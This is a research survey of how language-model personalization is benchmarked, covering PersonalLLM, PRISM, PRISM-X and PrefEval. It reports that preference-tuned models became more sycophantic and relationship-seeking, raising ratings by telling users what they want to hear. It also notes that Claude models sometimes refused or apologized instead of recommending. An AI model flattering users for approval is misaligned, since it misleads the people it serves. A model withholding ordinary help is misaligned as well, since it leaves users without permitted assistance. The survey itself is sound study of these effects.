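Later work found that the preference labels in a user's history can have little effect on a model's predictions. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested personalized reward models, which read a user's past choices and predict which of two new answers the user will prefer. They used three datasets, including PersonalLLM. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history, so that it described a person with the opposite taste, an average of 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct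 stayed the same.

The models did use the history. On one dataset, adding it raised a Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48.44% to 97.06%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user asked before, instead of which answers the user liked. Their method turns each past choice into a small change to the model's weights, pushing the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. It improved accuracy over earlier methods by up to 5.85 percentage points.

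On PersonalLLM, some of this resistance to swapped labels may be reasonable. Every user is a mixture of reward models that favor good answers, so a user with exactly reversed tastes can't occur, and a model that has learned this has some reason to discount the swapped labels. This explanation wouldn't apply to a dataset in which users do have opposite tastes.

### Borrowing from similar users

A new user has given little or no feedback, and that feedback may not be about the subject at hand. Recommendation services call this the cold-start problem and deal with it by looking at what similar customers liked. Because PersonalLLM can simulate any number of users, researchers can test the same approach with chatbots.

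Zollo and colleagues created a database of 10,000 earlier users, each with feedback on 50 prompts. The new users had feedback on only five random prompts. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. Describe each user by the average difference between the embeddings of the answers they liked and those they disliked.
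3. Find the 20 earlier users whose descriptions are closest to the new user's.
4. From the 1,000 pieces of feedback these 20 users have given, take the three whose prompts are most similar to the new question, and show the chatbot the answers those users liked.

Chatbots with this help did better than chatbots that saw five random examples from the new user, but Zollo and colleagues describe the gain as small. They had also tried describing users only by their likes or only by their dislikes, but describing them by the difference between the two worked best.

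Even the small gain is hard to interpret. The borrowed examples came from similar users and also concerned similar questions, while the new user's own examples were random. Relevant examples from randomly chosen users might have helped just as much. The search for similar users should also have been fairly easy. With α = 0.05, about 900 of the 10,000 earlier users put most of their weight on any given reward model, whereas real people probably don't fall so neatly into ten groups.

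*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) also reports modest gains from learning across users, of up to 6% over training a separate reward model for each person. But it found that personalization could lower results on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%. PersonalLLM has no separate check on safety or accuracy, so it would reveal such a loss only if the loss also lowered the simulated user's score.

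PersonalLLM's database has half a million pieces of feedback, and anyone can generate more. Human data on this scale hardly exist. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used PRISM to test a method for adapting to new users, and excluding participants with fewer than six conversations left 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each.

### Tastes that no mixture can produce

Zollo and colleagues chose ten reward models that do well on RewardBench, a test of how reliably a reward model picks the better of two answers. Developers train such models on choices pooled from many people, so each model predicts roughly what a typical rater would like. When two models disagree, the cause may be a difference between the groups of raters, but it may also be a difference in training data or an error. The ten models are also not independent of one another, since three come from the OpenAssistant project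 and three from one other developer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a newer test that asks about individual preferences and reports that leading reward models struggle with it, which points to the same weakness.

The formula also strictly limits what simulated users can prefer. If all ten reward models score answer A above answer B, every simulated user prefers A, because no set of positive weights can reverse that order. For the user who dislikes jazz and asks about New Orleans, all ten models may well score an answer that recommends the city's famous jazz clubs above one that leaves them out. If so, PersonalLLM cannot simulate this user, however many users it generates. It leaves out tastes that run against general opinion, which are also the ones a generic answer is most likely to get wrong.

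The users are simpler than people in other ways too. Their weights stay the same for every prompt, so a user can't prefer jokes in a chat but plain language in a letter. They never change their minds or make an inconsistent choice. They never explain their preferences, which rules out methods that ask the user questions.

Mixtures may still be a good model of taste in general. Online shops and film services have long predicted ratings by assuming that each customer's taste combines a few shared patterns. Bose and colleagues apply this idea to language models. Their method learns a small set of shared scoring functions from many users' choices, then estimates only the weights for a new user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) does something similar but allows negative weights, so a user can dislike what one of the functions rewards.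 Its system estimates a user's weights from 10 to 20 questions, chosen to be as informative as possible. In a test with real people, participants preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

That result supports mixtures of functions learned from people's disagreements. PersonalLLM instead mixes reward models built to predict general approval, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test whether such models can replace the learned functions. A win rate against default answers also does not show how much of the improvement other users would have liked just as much.

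### The comparison with ImageNet

Zollo and colleagues call PersonalLLM a testbed and don't claim that its simulated users are realistic. They compare it to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image recognition. They argue that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task, but was hard enough that methods that improved at it also improved on real applications. They expect methods that improve on PersonalLLM to do the same.

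The comparison with ImageNet is fair in terms of difficulty, because a chatbot on PersonalLLM has to infer a hidden taste from a handful of choices, as it would with a real user. But a program that learns to recognize a mixture of reward models may learn nothing about people, whereas a program can learn what beagles look like from ImageNet because its photographs show real dogs.

Testing on PersonalLLM also risks being circular. Bose and colleagues assume that every user is a weighted mixture of shared scoring functions, with positive weights that add up to 1, and Zollo and colleagues generate their simulated users the same way. A method built on that assumption should do well on PersonalLLM whether or not the assumption holds for real people, and a method that allows for moods or exceptions gains no advantage from doing so. Bose and colleagues also tested their method on ratings by real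 people, which is the right way to address this problem.

Failure on PersonalLLM is probably more informative than success. The simulated users are consistent, their tastes never change, and ten numbers describe each of them completely. A method that succeeds still has to be tested on people, but one that can't learn these tastes from examples is unlikely to do better with real users whose feedback is just as sparse.

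Evidence is mixed on whether progress with simulated users carries over to real ones. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, trained a model on synthetic preferences and report that it personalizes to real users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that benchmarks with simulated users may overestimate what systems can do. Neither finding settles the question for PersonalLLM, because the ImageNet argument is that methods should rank the same on the benchmark as they do with people. Researchers could check this by evaluating the same ten or twenty methods on PersonalLLM and with human ratings, then comparing the two rankings.

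## Ratings and experiments with real people

Comparing simulated users with real ones requires human ratings that record who gave them. Many older datasets lack this information, but PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, links every rating to a detailed profile of the participant. In 2025, Kirk led a team that brought back 530 of the 1,500 participants for *PRISM-X*, an experiment on whether people prefer models personalized to them.

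### The survey and the conversations

PRISM participants first completed a survey. They gave background details such as age, religion and country, and said how much various traits of an AI model mattered to them. They also imagined instructing a model how to behave and wrote, in their own words, the principles it should always follow. Common themes were factual accuracy, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness.

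Most participants then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something related to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and gave two answers at every later turn, which the participant also rated.

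PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 46 ratings per person. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about how long people like answers to be or how much formatting they prefer, though people presumably disagree about this.

### How far people disagree

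Participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 on average on the survey's 100-point sliders. They were far more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings that averaged 54 and spread widely across the scale.

After each conversation, participants rated how much the same traits had mattered in their choice of model. These ratings correlated only weakly with the survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models or the design of the task may have affected this result. The weak correlation is still a reason for caution about any benchmark that uses a person's stated wishes as the reference answer, since someone can ask for plain facts in a survey and then choose the friendliest reply. *Drift* (2025), which proposes a method for learning implicit preferences, similarly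 notes that a PRISM participant's profile is not guaranteed to match the taste behind their ratings.

Participants' backgrounds had some influence on what they talked about. Older participants, for example, discussed elections and travel more than younger ones. But most groups of similar questions came from a varied set of people. One such group, about whether God exists, included questions from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated answers differently even when they had asked the same thing, so differences in topic don't fully explain the disagreement.

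The ranking of the 21 models also varied by the raters' region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. These differences could easily be due to chance, because PRISM has only 60 participants from Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced very different orderings of the top ten models.

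A more robust result is that no model came close to pleasing everyone. When the model that American participants liked best appeared beside three others chosen at random, they picked it about 45% of the time. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another model more than half the time. That is probably partly because people rate inconsistently and partly because even the best model sometimes gives a poor answer. The 45% is therefore a limit on what one model can achieve, but we can't infer from it how much personalization would add.

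When a developer chooses one model for everyone, the result also depends on whose ratings it uses. In a simulation by Kirk and colleagues with the American data, people who were not men tended to be less satisfied with a model picked by 100 men than with one picked by a representative sample. A model picked by 100 white participants did well on average across the whole population, but that average hid worse results for non-white participants.

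### Turning the ratings into a test

Since PRISM has no fixed task, other researchers turn it into a test by hiding some of a person's ratings and having a model predict them. Suppose a participant scored four answers 90, 70, 40 and 35. These answers form six pairs, and for each pair the model predicts which answer the participant rated higher. Random guessing would get about half of them right. Researchers usually drop pairs with nearly equal scores, such as 40 and 35, because the difference may mean nothing.

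*PEARL* (2026) has a model choose among all four answers at once. The paper describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user identities, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate answers. PEARL's test keeps only the cases in which the best and worst answers are more than 30 points apart, which leaves 5,011 cases, or 18.5% of the total.

The most developed test of this kind is PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. It covers 723 people from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. Ryan and colleagues filtered the data in three steps:

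1. Keep only people with at least five usable pairs.
2. Have GPT-4o mini rate each question for how much room it leaves for personal taste, and use these ratings to remove unsuitable questions.
3. Keep only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagree about the better answer.

The PRISM part then contains 16,705 pairs, with a median of 22 per person. Ryan and colleagues compared several kinds of predictor, each built on Llama models of three sizes. One LLM judge received the person's demographics, and another received a running list of facts about the person, imitating ChatGPT's memory. SynthesizeMe, their own method, uses a model to guess why the person made each past choice, keeps the explanations that help predict the person's other choices, and condenses them into a short description. VPL, an earlier method, represents each person's taste as a list of numbers. The pooled reward model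 is trained on everyone's choices together and receives no information about the individual user.

| Predictor | Information about the person | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| LLM judge | Demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| LLM judge | List of remembered facts | 50.9% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe, best version | Past choices | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
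| VPL | Past choices | 58.3% | 58.2% | – |
| Pooled reward model | None | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe descriptions | Past choices | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

A model without personalization scored highest, at 64.3%. Adding descriptions of the individual changed the score by no more than the margin of error, which was nearly two points. Past choices did improve the LLM judges' scores, and with the largest model they helped more than demographics did. Stronger judges gained little from SynthesizeMe. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.5% without it and 57.8% with it.

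The comparison is unfair to the LLM judges in two ways. The third filter removed any pair in which all five judges recognized the better answer, so an LLM judge is bound to do badly on the remaining pairs. The pooled model also trained on tens of thousands of PRISM comparisons, including ones too sparse or too impersonal for the benchmark, while the judges had no such training. It may have learned what these raters as a group like in a 50-word answer, which helps prediction but isn't specific to any one person.

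Other teams have reached almost the same accuracy with pooled models. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.0% for a Qwen model on 278 participants whose ratings it had never seen. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one of the newer personalized methods, has a model write grading criteria for each person and situation, then averages the model's scores with scores based on similar people's preferences. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods across personalized reward benchmarks, and about 3% more from generating several sets of criteria per question.

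### Looking for the individual in the ratings

Pooled models could be hard to beat because people's tastes are similar, or because a few dozen ratings are too few to reveal how they differ. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried to separate these explanations. Like the method of Bose and colleagues, theirs gives each person a set of weights on shared scoring functions, but it splits the weights into two parts:

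*w*ᵤ = *w̄* + *δ*ᵤ

Here *w̄* is the same for everyone and *δ*ᵤ is how person *u* differs from it. Setting every *δ*ᵤ to zero gives a single reward model for the whole population, so the resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute.

On 15,754 held-out pairs from PRISM, the shared part alone was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the general-purpose reward model that Eldagla and colleagues started from. Adding the personal part did not reliably improve accuracy.

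Scarce data does not fully explain this. Eldagla and colleagues repeated the analysis on Community Alignment, a newer dataset, with 200 people who had made a median of 225 comparisons. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They also altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had exactly opposite tastes. With only 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so the method can detect a strong personal taste from few choices. Either the real differences are weaker than the artificial ones, or they take a form that this method can't represent, such as a taste that changes with the subject.

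Eldagla and colleagues also found a serious fault in the released code for LoRe, the method that Bose and colleagues had tested on human ratings as well as simulated users. The code stored preferred answers as ordinary text but rejected ones as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model. They report that Bose's team confirmed in private correspondence that the fault had affected LoRe's published figures. The human ratings therefore provide much less support for LoRe than they seemed to.

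The shortage of data per person still causes problems. *EXACT* (2026) reports an average of about 19.5 comparisons per participant. In its experiments, training a separate reward model for each of ten people gave accuracies from 49.6% to 58.9%, depending on the underlying language model. Shenfeld and colleagues addressed the shortage by having language models simulate the participants and supply 50 preferences per prompt. Their PRISM results therefore partly measure agreement with simulated people.

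### The PRISM-X experiment

All of these tests ask whether a model can predict old ratings. PRISM-X tests what users would actually notice, which is whether they like a personalized model's new answers better. Each of the 530 returning participants compared four models:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as its developer Meta released it.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with information about the participant in its instructions. Depending on the group, it had 8 or 70 billion parameters, and it received either demographics alone or demographics with a summary that GPT-4o had written from the participant's survey answers, conversations and ratings.
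- The pooled model was the same 8-billion-parameter Llama after further training on all PRISM participants' ratings.
- The individual model had similar training but also learned a separate setting for each participant.

The pooled model learned through direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a question *x* with a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, it minimizes

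−log *σ*( *β* · [ log( *π*(*y*₁|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₁|*x*) ) − log( *π*(*y*₂|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₂|*x*) ) ] )

Here *π* is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, *π*₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it, *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the trained model may move from the original. The quantity shrinks when training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

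In the individual model, the probabilities also depend on the user. The system represents each user by ten soft tokens, which are lists of numbers placed before the question where words would normally go. Each user's soft tokens are a weighted mixture of components shared by all users. Training balances two versions of the formula, one with the user's own tokens and one with tokens for a generic user, so that the model also works for new users.

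Participants had one round of conversations on each of the three original PRISM categories and one on a new subject, emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed an opening message, saw one answer from each model and picked a favorite. They then chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models had neutral labels, and their positions on the screen varied at random.

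| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with the generic model | Weekly price compared with the generic model | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 points | −$0.22 | 262 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 points | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 points | +$0.43 | 355 characters |

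Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, including on emotional wellbeing. The pooled model, which has no information about the user, achieved three quarters of the individual model's ratings advantage over the generic model. Tuning to the individual added a statistically significant 1.46 points on a 100-point scale over the pooled model. The difference in first choices between these two models fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and their final rankings showed no reliable difference.

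Prism-X suggests that the pooled model may already be somewhat personalized. People who ask similar questions may like similar answers, so a model that learns which answers suit which questions will partly suit the people who ask them. Participants who returned to their old subjects would have benefited from this even if the model knew nothing about them.

Even the 1.46 points may not come entirely from information about the participant. The individual model was trained differently from the pooled one, and no participant tried it with a stranger's soft tokens. That test would have been a useful control, because on LaMP, records from matched strangers worked almost as well as the user's own.

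Asking participants which model felt personalized isn't conclusive either, because people may assume that an answer they like was tailored to them. After the opening message, the answer they found most personalized was also their favorite in 79.4% of trials.

### Length, flattery and friendliness

Participants tended to choose longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in the first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that the participant would choose it. Kirk and colleagues had found the same tendency in the original ratings despite the 50-word limit, so tuning on those ratings could be expected to produce longer answers.

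When the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage over the generic one, while the individual model kept a significant lead. This is the best evidence in PRISM-X that the personal settings add something. But if a longer answer was better because it contained more useful advice, the adjustment removes that benefit along with the appeal of length itself.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 grade the models' answers from 1 to 10 on four traits, including sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool). The next table compares the two tuned models with the other two and shows how participants' ratings varied with each trait when length and the other traits stayed the same.

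| Trait | Change with tuning, on a 10-point scale | Difference in participants' rating per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear difference |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much each trait could matter. Greater specificity would correspond to about 2.2 rating points, greater sycophancy to about 1.1 and more relationship-seeking to about 0.7. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the traits caused the higher ratings. They suggest that much of the improvement from tuning was useful detail, and a smaller but real part was flattery and friendliness.

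This is a problem for any benchmark that uses ratings as the reference answer, because a model can raise its score by telling people what they want to hear. PRISM-X sessions averaged 52 minutes and covered four subjects and four models. A participant might enjoy flattery for that long but tire of it or come to depend on it over months of use. The researchers warn of long-term harm but didn't measure it.

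### Why the prompted model did badly

The poor result for prompting seems surprising because commercial assistants mostly personalize by adding saved instructions or memories to the prompt. The researchers don't treat it as a general finding, because their prompts were not optimized, the Llama models were small compared with commercial ones, and the prompted answers were the shortest. After they adjusted for length, the prompted model was no longer significantly less popular than the generic one in first choices and rankings.

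The kind of information probably mattered too. The researchers describe the differences between their prompting groups as minimal, but they report average ratings of 52 for demographics alone and 59 for the version with a summary. The individual model averaged 65, which puts the generic model at about 59. On these figures, the summary made no difference to ratings, and most of the drop below the generic model came from telling the model the participant's age, gender and job. Ryan and colleagues also found demographics less useful than past choices, at least with their largest model.

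PRISM-X gives little evidence that memory features fail in large commercial assistants, but it shows that information about a user can make answers worse. A benchmark can detect this only if it includes a generic model for comparison.

Participants also found some sources of personal information more acceptable than others. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences and ratings, averaged 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that infer preferences from other information averaged 52.5. Chat history, which many benchmarks depend on, fell in the middle. Participants thought it was useful but felt it gave them less control.

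### Stated wishes after two years

The individual model and the summaries both relied on data from 2023. The share of participants who used language models daily had since risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had dropped from 19.4% to 2.1%.

Participants' stated wishes changed much less. When shown the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited it, mostly with small changes. When the researchers sorted the wishes into themes, only the desire for personalized guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

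This is encouraging for systems that store a user's general instructions. But people can easily agree with their own words when a researcher shows them again, and a wish for accurate and polite answers is unlikely to change. The 92% is weak evidence about narrower preferences, such as a taste for Socratic discussion, which a new job can change. Li and colleagues studied such changes in their 13-week survey.

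### GPT-4o in the participants' place

The researchers also tested how well GPT-4o could replace the participants, since the experiment had a known result for each person. They gave it each person's demographics, written wishes and description of their values, and told it to play that person. In one version, it read the participant's conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them, as a simulated user in a benchmark would.

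GPT-4o reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. It did much worse on individuals. To find out how much accuracy was reasonable to expect, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the ratings that participant had just given the same conversations.

They also measured agreement across whole rankings with Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with the difference divided by six. Tau was 0.11 for GPT-4o after its own conversations, 0.22 when it read the participant's conversations, and 0.57 for the participants' own ratings. If one ignores ties, these values convert into the percentages in the last column.

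| Source of the prediction | Picked the participant's favorite | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

In the last row, people's own ratings and rankings agree on only about 79% of pairs, so a pooled reward model's score of 64% on the PRISM benchmarks is better than it looks. The two figures come from different conversations, and PersonalRewardBench leaves out near-ties, so 79% is only a rough guide to the best possible score.

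The near-perfect correlation is based on only four models, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. It also obscures the most important disagreement, which is that GPT-4o ranked the pooled model above the individual one when it read the real conversations, while people ranked them the other way round. A developer who relied on GPT-4o's ranking would have concluded that tuning to the individual wasn't worth the effort.

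Averages can match even when the individual predictions are nearly worthless. Suppose a simulator ignored the participants and picked favorites at random, but in the same proportions as their first choices: 31.8% for the individual model, 28.5% for the pooled one, 22.0% for the generic one and 17.7% for the prompted one. Its totals would match the human totals exactly. Yet it would pick the right favorite for only

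0.318² + 0.285² + 0.220² + 0.177² ≈ 0.26

or 26% of people. It could do better by always naming the individual model, which came first in roughly a third of the final rankings, judging by the odds that the researchers report. GPT-4o's 32.3% after its own conversations is no better than that.

GPT-4o got the averages right partly because its judgments matched many of the participants' general tastes. It also favored longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers, which was enough to rank the four models roughly correctly without any insight into individual participants.

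Some of GPT-4o's errors also canceled out. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its input best in 44.9% of trials and the last in only 7.2%. People ranked the model in each screen position best close to 25% of the time. Because the researchers shuffled the order each time, every model benefited equally from GPT-4o's position bias, and it barely affected the overall ranking. But in any single trial, the order could easily decide which model GPT-4o ranked best.

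GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers note that newer simulators use more advanced methods than a written profile. Better simulators may well close part of the gap, but to show this, their developers would have to report accuracy for individuals and compare it with both human consistency and a simulator that always picks the most popular model.

The simulated conversations also differed from real ones. GPT-4o tended to raise general policy debates such as universal basic income, while people brought up abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and recent news. On the 10-point scales, simulated users scored 3.41 for sycophancy toward the model and 2.27 for naturalness of writing, while real users scored 1.18 and 7.28. When a real user became more flattering, the model tended to become more flattering in its next answer, but when a simulated user did, the model tended to become less flattering.

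Simulated users also revealed more about themselves without being asked, and often copied phrases from their profiles. For example, a simulated user is more likely to state a dislike of jazz that a real user may show only by skipping a suggestion. Preferences may therefore be easier to find in a benchmark whose conversations come from a language model than in real use.

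## Scripted conversations with a planted preference

In the simplest PrefEval items, the user states a preference outright in the first message. The benchmark then measures whether a model still respects that preference several or several hundred turns later. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, presented PrefEval in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

PrefEval contains 1,000 preference-question pairs, about 50 for each of 20 topics such as restaurants, hotels, skincare, cars and pets. Claude 3 Sonnet generated about 10,000 candidates. Human labelers and language models then removed pairs in which the question contradicted the preference, already took it into account, or lacked the information needed for an answer. To find difficult pairs, the team had five language models answer the questions without seeing the preferences, and favored pairs where the answers violated the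 preference most often. About 3,000 pairs remained, and the team chose the final 1,000 by hand.

Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 items:

- In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence.
- In the choice-based form, the user asks an easier question on the same subject, the assistant offers four options, and the user picks the only one that fits. One user who dislikes pixel art picks *Horizon Zero Dawn* over three games with pixel graphics and remarks that the others don't appeal.
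- In the persona-driven form, the user talks about something else for four to eight turns and mentions the preference once in passing. A school librarian who is planning a reading event, for example, mentions looking for gluten-free snacks because of a severe intolerance.

One of the explicit items concerns hotels in Rome. It runs as follows:

1. In the first turn, the user says that they would rather not stay in historic properties, which they find old-fashioned.
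2. Unrelated turns follow, anywhere from none to about 300. They come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and 25 language models. One stretch might be about a programming error and the next about a poem.
3. The user asks for some of the best hotels in Rome. Many of the city's well-known hotels are in historic buildings, so a generic answer will probably include some.
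4. The model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply respects the preference.

### From reply to verdict

The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, answers four yes-or-no questions about each reply in separate prompts: whether the reply breaks the preference, whether it mentions any user preference, whether the preference it mentions differs from the real one, and whether it gives useful recommendations. The combination of answers determines the type of error. The last column shows what each type could look like in the Rome example.

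| Verdict | Breaks the preference | Mentions a preference | Gets the preference wrong | Helpful | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-unaware violation | Yes | No | – | Yes | Recommends a converted palace |
| Preference hallucination violation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommends the palace because the user loves old buildings |
| Inconsistency violation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Notes the dislike of historic hotels, then recommends the palace |
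| Unhelpful response | No | Either | – | No | Apologizes for not knowing the user's tastes and names no hotel |
| Pass | No | Either | – | Yes | Recommends recently built hotels |

A reply can pass without mentioning the preference. It can include a historic hotel if it acknowledges the preference and explains the exception. The judge doesn't check facts, so a reply passes if it recommends a "modern" hotel that is two hundred years old. Zhao and colleagues consider factual accuracy a separate question.

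The judge's instructions are unclear about inconsistency violations, in which a reply acknowledges the preference and then breaks it without explanation. They call for a "yes" on the first question if the reply breaks the preference without acknowledging it or giving a reason, and a "no" if the reply acknowledges the preference and explains the exception. An inconsistency violation fits neither rule, so the number of these errors depends partly on how Claude 3 Sonnet handled the ambiguity.

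Zhao and colleagues checked 200 random verdicts by hand and found that 5% were wrong. In another check of 100 verdicts for each form, people agreed with the judge's final verdict on 97% of explicit, 92% of choice-based and 96% of persona-driven items. Errors of this size can't explain the large effects that PrefEval found, but they make it pointless to compare models only a few points apart.

### How quickly accuracy fell

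All the models in the original study date from 2024 or slightly earlier. They followed an explicit preference about 80% of the time when the question came directly after it. With five turns of other chat in between, accuracy was below 30%. Zhao and colleagues describe it as close to zero from 30 turns onward.

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy falls below 10% after ten turns for most models, but this is true only of the implicit forms of preference. Averaged over all topics, the six main models followed explicit preferences 9.7% to 17.4% of the time at ten turns, and only one was below 10%.

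Accuracy also never reached zero. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged about 8% at both 70 and 300 turns. These passes may have had little to do with memory, because a generic answer sometimes respects a preference by luck. For example, someone with a phobia of birds who asks for a good apartment pet may well get a recommendation for a cat. Luck would also explain why the model still scored about 21% on pets at 300 turns but only 2% on travel activities.

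The strongest models took only the restaurant questions. The leaderboard in Amazon Science's *PrefEval Benchmark*, the project's code repository, gives these results for explicit preferences:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5% | 96% | 4% | 36% |
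| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5% | 68% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |

The published percentages suggest that there are 56 restaurant questions, so the difference between 2% and 9% is only four questions. The reminder makes far larger differences.

### Losing a preference and leaving it unused

The reminder is a one-sentence instruction after the question to consider the earlier discussion and follow the user's preference. It doesn't repeat the preference, so if the model now answers correctly, it must already have been able to find the preference in the conversation.

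This can separate two failures that look identical to the user. A model may recommend the palace in Rome because it can no longer recall the preference, or because it gives the generic default even though it can recall the preference.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, is the clearest example of the second failure. At 300 turns, the reminder raised its accuracy from 14% to 98%. It could evidently find a preference stated about 100,000 tokens earlier on nearly every question, but seldom used it without the reminder. Zhao and colleagues caution that comparing o1-preview with the other models may be unfair, since it can do more computation before it answers.

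Gemini 1.5 Pro had the same problem at ten turns, where the reminder raised its accuracy from 7% to 91%. At 300 turns, the reminder didn't help at all, so by then the model had presumably lost the preference.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are harder to interpret. With the reminder, it did much worse than the older Claude 3 Sonnet, even at ten turns. One possible reason is that the judge marks a reply as unhelpful if it begins by apologizing for not knowing the user's preferences, even if recommendations follow. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude models refused to answer more often than Mistral models, especially in long conversations. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this too, its 2% score at 300 turns reflects refusals as well as bad recommendations. A refusal would only annoy a user with a peanut allergy, whereas a bad recommendation could be dangerous.

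The table shows how the two failures change with length, averaged over all 20 topics. The last column gives results with retrieval, in which a program finds the five earlier exchanges closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt.

| Model | Turns | Unprompted | Reminder | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10 | 13.4% | 99.0% | 92.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70 | 7.8% | 86.8% | 77.7% |
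| Claude 3 Sonnet | 300 | 8.1% | 54.9% | 69.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | 15.8% | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70 | 8.8% | 48.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 300 | 7.5% | 31.8% | 51.4% |

At ten turns, the reminder raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 13.4% to 99.0%, so almost none of its failures came from forgetting. The steep drop in accuracy without the reminder over the first few turns therefore mostly shows models returning to generic defaults. One explanation is that models treat a preference stated just before the question as part of it, but treat the question as a new request after a few turns on other subjects.

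Models forget the preference later in the conversation, but this is hard to see in the unprompted scores because they are already near their minimum. Between 10 and 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 44 points with the reminder but only about 5 points unprompted.

The position of the preference matters as well as its distance from the question. In 100-turn conversations, both Claude 3 models did worst when the preference was around turn 50, and better when it was near the beginning or the end. The main experiments always put it at the beginning, which makes them fairly easy in this respect.

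### What retrieval can and cannot fix

The retrieval prompt also asks the model to follow any relevant preferences it finds, which is itself a reminder, so retrieval should be compared with the reminder alone. For both models in the table, retrieval was slightly worse than the reminder at ten turns but better at 300, by 15 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 20 for Claude 3 Haiku. Retrieval makes up for some of the forgetting in long conversations, but it adds little when the model can still find the preference by itself.

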